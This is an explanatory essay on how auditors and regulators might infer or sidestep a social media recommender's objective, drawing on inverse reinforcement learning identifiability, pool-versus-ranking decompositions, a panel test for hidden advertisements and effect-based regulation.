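Each w is the weight given to a reaction, and each p is the predicted probability of that reaction. The observer sees the k posts and their order, but not the weights, the predictions or the pool.

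With all three unknown, an auditor can rule out almost nothing by looking at a feed. Suppose the auditor suspects that a platform ranks only by likes. Any order of posts fits this theory if the predicted chance of a like falls from the top of the feed to the bottom and is lower still for every post left out. The same order also fits the theory that the platform ranks only by replies, if the predicted chance of a reply follows that pattern.

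The auditor can estimate the predictions separately, for instance by assuming that they are accurate and measuring how often similar users like or reply to each post. The order in which two posts rank can then narrow the range of possible weights. In the earlier example, post B ranks above post A only if a reply is worth more than two thirds of a like. Suppose that B does rank first, and that post C (with a 12% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply) ranks above post D (4% and 2%). A reply must then also be worth less than eight likes. The auditor still doesn't know the exact ratio but can rule out 27, the ratio in Twitter's 2023 formula.

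These limits depend on the assumed predictions. If the platform had actually predicted an 11% chance of a like for B, above A's 10%, B would outrank A however little a reply counted, and the lower limit would disappear. A post that never appears is even harder to interpret, because it may have scored badly or the retrieval model may not have picked it.

### Two objectives, one feed

Explanations that predict the same data are observationally equivalent. Suppose one platform ranks videos by the share of each video that it expects the user to watch. Another ranks them by predicted satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, but predicts satisfaction from watching alone:

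predicted satisfaction = 1 + 4 × expected share watched

For three videos with expected shares of 90%, 60% and 30%, predicted satisfaction is 4.6, 3.4 and 2.2. Both platforms show the videos in the same order, and would under any formula in which more watching means more satisfaction. One company may want to please its users and the other only to keep them watching, but nobody could tell which was which from their feeds.

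The feeds can differ if the second platform also uses explicit feedback. Suppose it subtracts 3 points from any video on a topic the user has rejected, and the user has rejected the topic of the first video. That video's score falls to 1.6 and it drops from first place to last, while the other platform still shows it first. The two objectives therefore produce different feeds only where watching and explicit feedback conflict.

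Such conflicts are uncommon in ordinary use because people rarely press the buttons, so an auditor has to create them. Kaplan and colleagues did this on TikTok with their "Not interested" test. The results showed that TikTok doesn't rank videos by watch time alone, but it could still be ranking them for retention.

To separate retention from satisfaction, an auditor would need cases where the two conflict, such as people who keep returning to a feed they are unhappy with. A few dozen bots can't create such a conflict, because the platform learns from millions of users what brings people back.

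### What inverse reinforcement learning adds

In machine learning, inferring an agent's reward function (what it is trying to achieve) from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An auditor faces a similar problem, in which the agent is the recommender and the reward function is its objective.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three sources of ambiguity. First, an agent with no preferences might do anything, so "it has no preferences" fits any behaviour. Second, some changes to a reward function don't change behaviour. A platform that doubled every weight, or added the same number to every post's score, would show exactly the same feed. Experiments can't remove either ambiguity, but neither matters much to an auditor. The third is more serious because two genuinely different objectives can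 lead to the same behaviour in a particular situation, as with the two video platforms.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer can remove this third ambiguity by watching the same agent in several well-chosen situations. A few situations are enough if the observer can design them freely. If the observer has to choose from a fixed list, at each step picking the situation that should rule out the most candidate objectives is nearly optimal.

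An auditor can therefore learn more from one experiment in which the suspected objectives would produce different feeds than from many hours of ordinary scrolling. To find out whether replies count for more than likes, an auditor could have test accounts follow people who post both pretty photographs, which attract likes, and provocative questions, which attract replies. Changes to the platform can help too. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, as the European Commission wants, auditors could compare feeds from before and after. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), different kinds of data can complement each other. Survey answers might therefore distinguish two objectives that behaviour alone can't.

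Amin and Singh's result doesn't transfer fully to feeds. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's situation, that the agent chooses perfectly and that its reward stays the same between experiments. An auditor doesn't know the candidate pool, and the recommender makes mistakes. The platform may also change its weights between experiments, in which case the auditor would be combining evidence about two objectives.

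Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review work on the difficulty of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In one earlier study, wrong assumptions about the options open to an agent sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inference. An auditor would make this mistake by concluding that a platform preferred an angry post to a calm one when the calm post was never among the posts it could show. Another study found that inferring an agent's goals and its decision-making process together, from a single stream of behaviour, always allows some badly wrong solutions. A feed with good aims and poor predictions, for example, could show the same posts as one with bad aims and good predictions.

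A recommender also acts imperfectly while it is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of an agent that is still learning, using the example of a user discovering which films they like. An auditor has the same difficulty inferring the objective of a recommender that has little data on a new account.

When several answers fit the data, researchers have often added assumptions until only one remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* instead describes the full range of answers that fit. An auditor can do the same by reporting that a reply is worth between two thirds of a like and eight likes.

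Some researchers start from a list of possible recommenders and ask which one best explains what users did. Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, tested this on artificial data built from a database of academic papers, with authors as users and collaborations as their actions. In one test, a standard collaborative-filtering method generated the data. A model that assumed this method classified 98.4% of possible links between authors correctly, compared with 84.5% for one that assumed no recommender. But a model that assumed a different personalised method reached 96.4%, so similar recommenders may be hard to tell apart.

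The approach can choose only from the recommenders on its list. It also identifies a type of algorithm but not its objective, since a company could train the same algorithm to predict clicks or survey answers. Skalse and Abate make the related point that someone who only wants to copy an agent's behaviour doesn't need to infer its true goals. So a simulation that reproduces a platform's feed well may still have the wrong objective.

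### How much comes from the pool, and how much from the ranking?

An auditor can sometimes narrow down the cause of an effect without knowing the objective. Suppose that political posts make up 10% of a user's chronological feed and 18% of the algorithmic one. The chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts. Half of the algorithmic feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow, and 20% of the posts available from those accounts are political. A feed that drew equally and at random from both groups would contain:

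0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15% political posts

The wider pool alone accounts for 5 of the 8 extra points, leaving 3 for ranking. An auditor who attributed all 8 to ranking would overstate its effect almost threefold.

The 20% is hard to measure because it refers to all the posts the system could have shown from unfollowed accounts, and an outsider sees only those it did show. If ranking favoured political posts from these accounts, the posts shown would be more political than the full pool. An auditor who estimated the pool from the posts shown would then underestimate the effect of ranking.

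The split also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose that posts from unfollowed accounts are 20% political both in the feed and in the pool. For the algorithmic feed to be 18% political overall, its posts from followed accounts must be 16% political, so ranking raised their political share from 10% to 16%. If the auditor applies the ranking first, while the feed contains only followed accounts, ranking adds 6 points and the wider pool then adds 2. Both calculations are correct. The 3 points measure what ranking adds when half the feed comes from unfollowed accounts, and the 6 points measure what it would add to a feed of followed accounts only.

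The same calculation shows how much is uncertain about X. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) quotes an earlier description of X as taking half of the posts it shows a user from accounts the user doesn't follow. Morosini and colleagues found in November 2024 that political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed and about 43.4% of For You. If the half-and-half split still applied, the wider pool would explain the whole increase if about 49% of the posts available from unfollowed accounts were political, and none of it if 38% were. Either figure seems possible just after a US presidential election.

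An auditor can avoid estimating the unknown pool by comparing only the posts from followed accounts in the two feeds. Any difference comes from how the system selects among those accounts' posts, which may reflect filters as well as the value model.

The platform may still be responsible for an effect attributed to the pool. The company decided how much of the feed should come from accounts the user doesn't follow, and it chose a retrieval model that looks for posts matching the user's past engagement. If it made both choices to increase time spent, all 8 points could result from that goal, even though the value model added only 3.

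### Six rival explanations

Suppose users keep receiving posts they say they don't want. The objective may explain this, but so may any of the causes in this table.

| Rival explanation | Test that would separate it from the objective | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Content supply: the platform has many such posts | Compare the feed with the pool it was drawn from | Logs of candidates; a random sample of public posts is a rough substitute |
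| User behaviour: people watch or follow what they say they don't want | Give test accounts the same fixed behaviour, or assign feeds to people at random | Test accounts or volunteers |
| Prediction error: the system tries to predict what users want but gets it wrong | Compare the predictions with users' later reactions and survey answers | Logs of predictions, and answers from the same users |
| Moderation: a filter removes competing posts or misses bad ones | Compare the list of posts before and after filtering | Logs from inside the system |
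| Advertising: someone paid for the posts | Remove labelled advertisements, then look for a few unwanted items that reach many people | Many users' feeds, with a yes-or-no rating of each item |
| Exploration: the system is trying out posts to learn what the user likes | Check whether the unwanted posts vary widely and become rarer as the system learns | Long-running accounts; logs that mark exploratory posts would settle it |

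Outsiders don't need the platform's help to test whether user behaviour caused an effect, and they can partly test for supply, advertising and exploration. Moderation is harder to test for. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who sees only a system's outputs can't study its filters separately from the rest of the system.

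Prediction error may be the hardest explanation to rule out because its effects can look like those of a bad objective. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users were less likely to want the political tweets in the algorithmic feed than those in the chronological one. A ranking that ignored users' wishes could have caused this, but so could one that tried to follow them and predicted them badly. If the errors were random, the feed should show too few attention-grabbing posts about as often as too many, so a consistent tilt towards such posts is evidence against random error.

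However, errors can tilt towards what people watch without anyone intending it, because explicit feedback is scarce. If a company knows this and still doesn't collect more feedback, it is much harder to tell a mistake from an objective.

Sharma and colleagues classify causal audits by whether the auditor changes the recommendations, other users' data or the user's own reactions. An outsider can control how a test account reacts, and can use a browser extension to change which recommendations a volunteer sees. With enough accounts, an outsider might also alter other users' data. But none of these interventions changes the objective, which only the company can change on a live platform.

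### When a panel of users can catch a biased recommender

In one special case, outsiders can distinguish deliberate bias from honest mistakes with mathematical guarantees. Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations*, consider a recommender that mixes unlabelled advertisements with its recommendations. A single user can't tell an advertisement from a poor recommendation, but a group of users may be able to, because poor recommendations differ from person to person while the same advertisements recur across the group.

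Their test works as follows:

1. In each round, every member of a panel receives one recommendation and reports whether it was satisfactory.
2. For each item, the test counts how many members have received it so far and found it unsatisfactory.
3. The test adds up the highest counts, using one item in the first round, two in the second and so on.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, the test declares the recommender biased. Otherwise another round begins, up to a fixed limit.

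Suppose 100 people each receive 8 recommendations from a catalogue of 9,000 items, and 35% of the recommendations come from a pool of 8 advertisements. They will receive about 280 advertisements, or 35 copies of each. If we count how often each item is recommended to someone who doesn't want it, and hardly anyone wants the advertisements, the eight highest counts will add up to nearly 280. Now suppose an honest recommender picks 10% of its recommendations at random to learn. Few items will come up twice among these 80 picks, so their eight highest counts will add up to only about 8.

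Krishnasamy and colleagues prove that, for large enough catalogues, the test rarely accuses an honest recommender and rarely misses a biased one. The proof requires several conditions:

- The pool contains no more advertisements than there are rounds.
- Advertisements make up a large enough share of recommendations. As a rough guide, this share has to be well above log(m)/n, where m is the number of items and n the number of panel members. For 9,000 items and 100 people, log(m)/n is about 9%.
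- Panel members don't want most of the advertisements, and they report their satisfaction accurately.
- An honest recommender estimates tastes fairly well, and its errors are independent from one user to the next.

The guarantee is weak for catalogues of realistic size. The proof limits the chance of a false accusation to 2 × rounds ÷ √items, or 84% for the 40 rounds and roughly 9,000 items in most of the researchers' simulations. But in the simulations, which used ratings from Amazon, Netflix and the film site MovieLens, false accusations were close to zero. Panels of 70 to 100 people were enough to detect a biased recommender that had eight advertisements to choose from. With more advertisements, the recommender could match them to people's tastes, and the test missed more of the biased recommenders.

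A simpler test based on average satisfaction did worse. The researchers set its threshold to work well when 10% of recommendations were exploratory. The test then wrongly flagged a recommender that explored 20% of the time, because exploration and advertising both lower average satisfaction.

Social media feeds rarely meet the conditions of the proof. A large platform can choose from a huge number of advertisements and target them, so 100 users may seldom see the same unwanted one. A more basic problem is that the proof covers only honest recommenders, which favour items that suit the user better, and biased ones, which favour a few fixed items regardless of users' tastes. A feed that ranks by engagement, such as watch time, may be neither. It could send dieting videos to one person and betting videos to another, leaving both unhappy without any one video getting many complaints.

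The test can also detect a pattern that nobody paid for. If many people can't look away from the same car-crash video and wish they hadn't seen it, that video will get many complaints. A positive result therefore shows that a few unwanted items reach many people, but not why. If auditors counted complaints by author instead of by post, they might be able to use the test to check whether a feed favours one account, as in the reported boost to Elon Musk's posts in 2023.

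### Do regulators need to know the objective?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets an auditor choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. It can reveal a failure but gives little help in tracing the cause, and the results depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try. A company that knows the tests can also adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

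"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should have access to a model's internal workings and to "outside-the-box" information, which includes code, documentation, data and the findings of internal evaluations. The paper covers AI systems in general, and many of its examples are language models. For an auditor of feeds, the outside-the-box information probably matters more, because a neural network's parameters may help explain how it predicts a like but won't show why the company wants likes.

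Outsiders who audit feeds don't have full black-box access. They can control how a test account behaves, but not which posts are available or what millions of other users have done. Morosini and colleagues add that an auditor can't rerun the algorithm with one input changed, and has to observe live accounts instead.

Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, but consider it the necessary minimum because it provides evidence about the system people actually use. Knowing the training objective isn't enough, since the same training procedure can produce models that behave differently. They accept that black-box tests can't reveal developers' intentions, which often matter in US law. They suggest that an inside audit might have exposed the problems with Facebook's emoji weight earlier, since the company didn't detect them until 2019.

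Regulators can avoid having to identify the objective by making rules about effects. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, consider rules that require an algorithm to behave similarly for two inputs. For example, a rule might require a platform to show similar medical advice on COVID-19 to left-leaning and right-leaning users. The auditor runs the algorithm on both inputs and tests whether the feeds differ by more than chance would explain. The feeds count as similar if nobody could confidently tell from users' later decisions which input had produced their feed. The test is the same whether the platform's objective is clicks, time spent or anything else.

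*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) applies the same idea to a platform's feed and a baseline feed for the same user, such as a chronological one, and would require the two to have similar effects on users' decisions. This rule would still apply if the platform changed its algorithm, and it would protect trade secrets. But if someone follows conspiracy theorists, the baseline will be full of conspiracy theories and the rule won't remove them, as the researchers acknowledge. The rule could also penalise a platform for improving on the baseline, for example by demoting insults that a user doesn't want to see. Both proposals assume that auditors can run the algorithm on inputs of their choice, which platforms would have to allow.

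A regulator can enforce a rule about effects without knowing the objective, as in the European Commission's rabbit-hole case against TikTok. The cause matters more when a regulator accuses a company of acting deliberately or tells it what to change. For example, removing viewing time from the value model may do little if unwanted videos mostly come from retrieval, or if the company replaces viewing time with another signal that closely tracks it. A regulator could instead order the company to reduce the effect and then measure it again, leaving the company to find the cause.

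Whether outsiders can trace an effect to the objective also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare a legal presumption to the null hypothesis in a statistical test, the assumption that stands until the evidence overturns it. If the law presumes that the objective is harmless until outsiders have ruled out all six rival explanations, they will rarely succeed, because the company holds most of the evidence about candidates, predictions and filters. If the law requires a company to explain a harmful pattern once someone has demonstrated it, the company has a reason to produce that evidence. A platform that blames the supply of posts could show which candidates it had, and one that blames prediction error could show its predictions. Auditors would still need their own recordings of feeds to check that the company hadn't released only the logs that helped its case.
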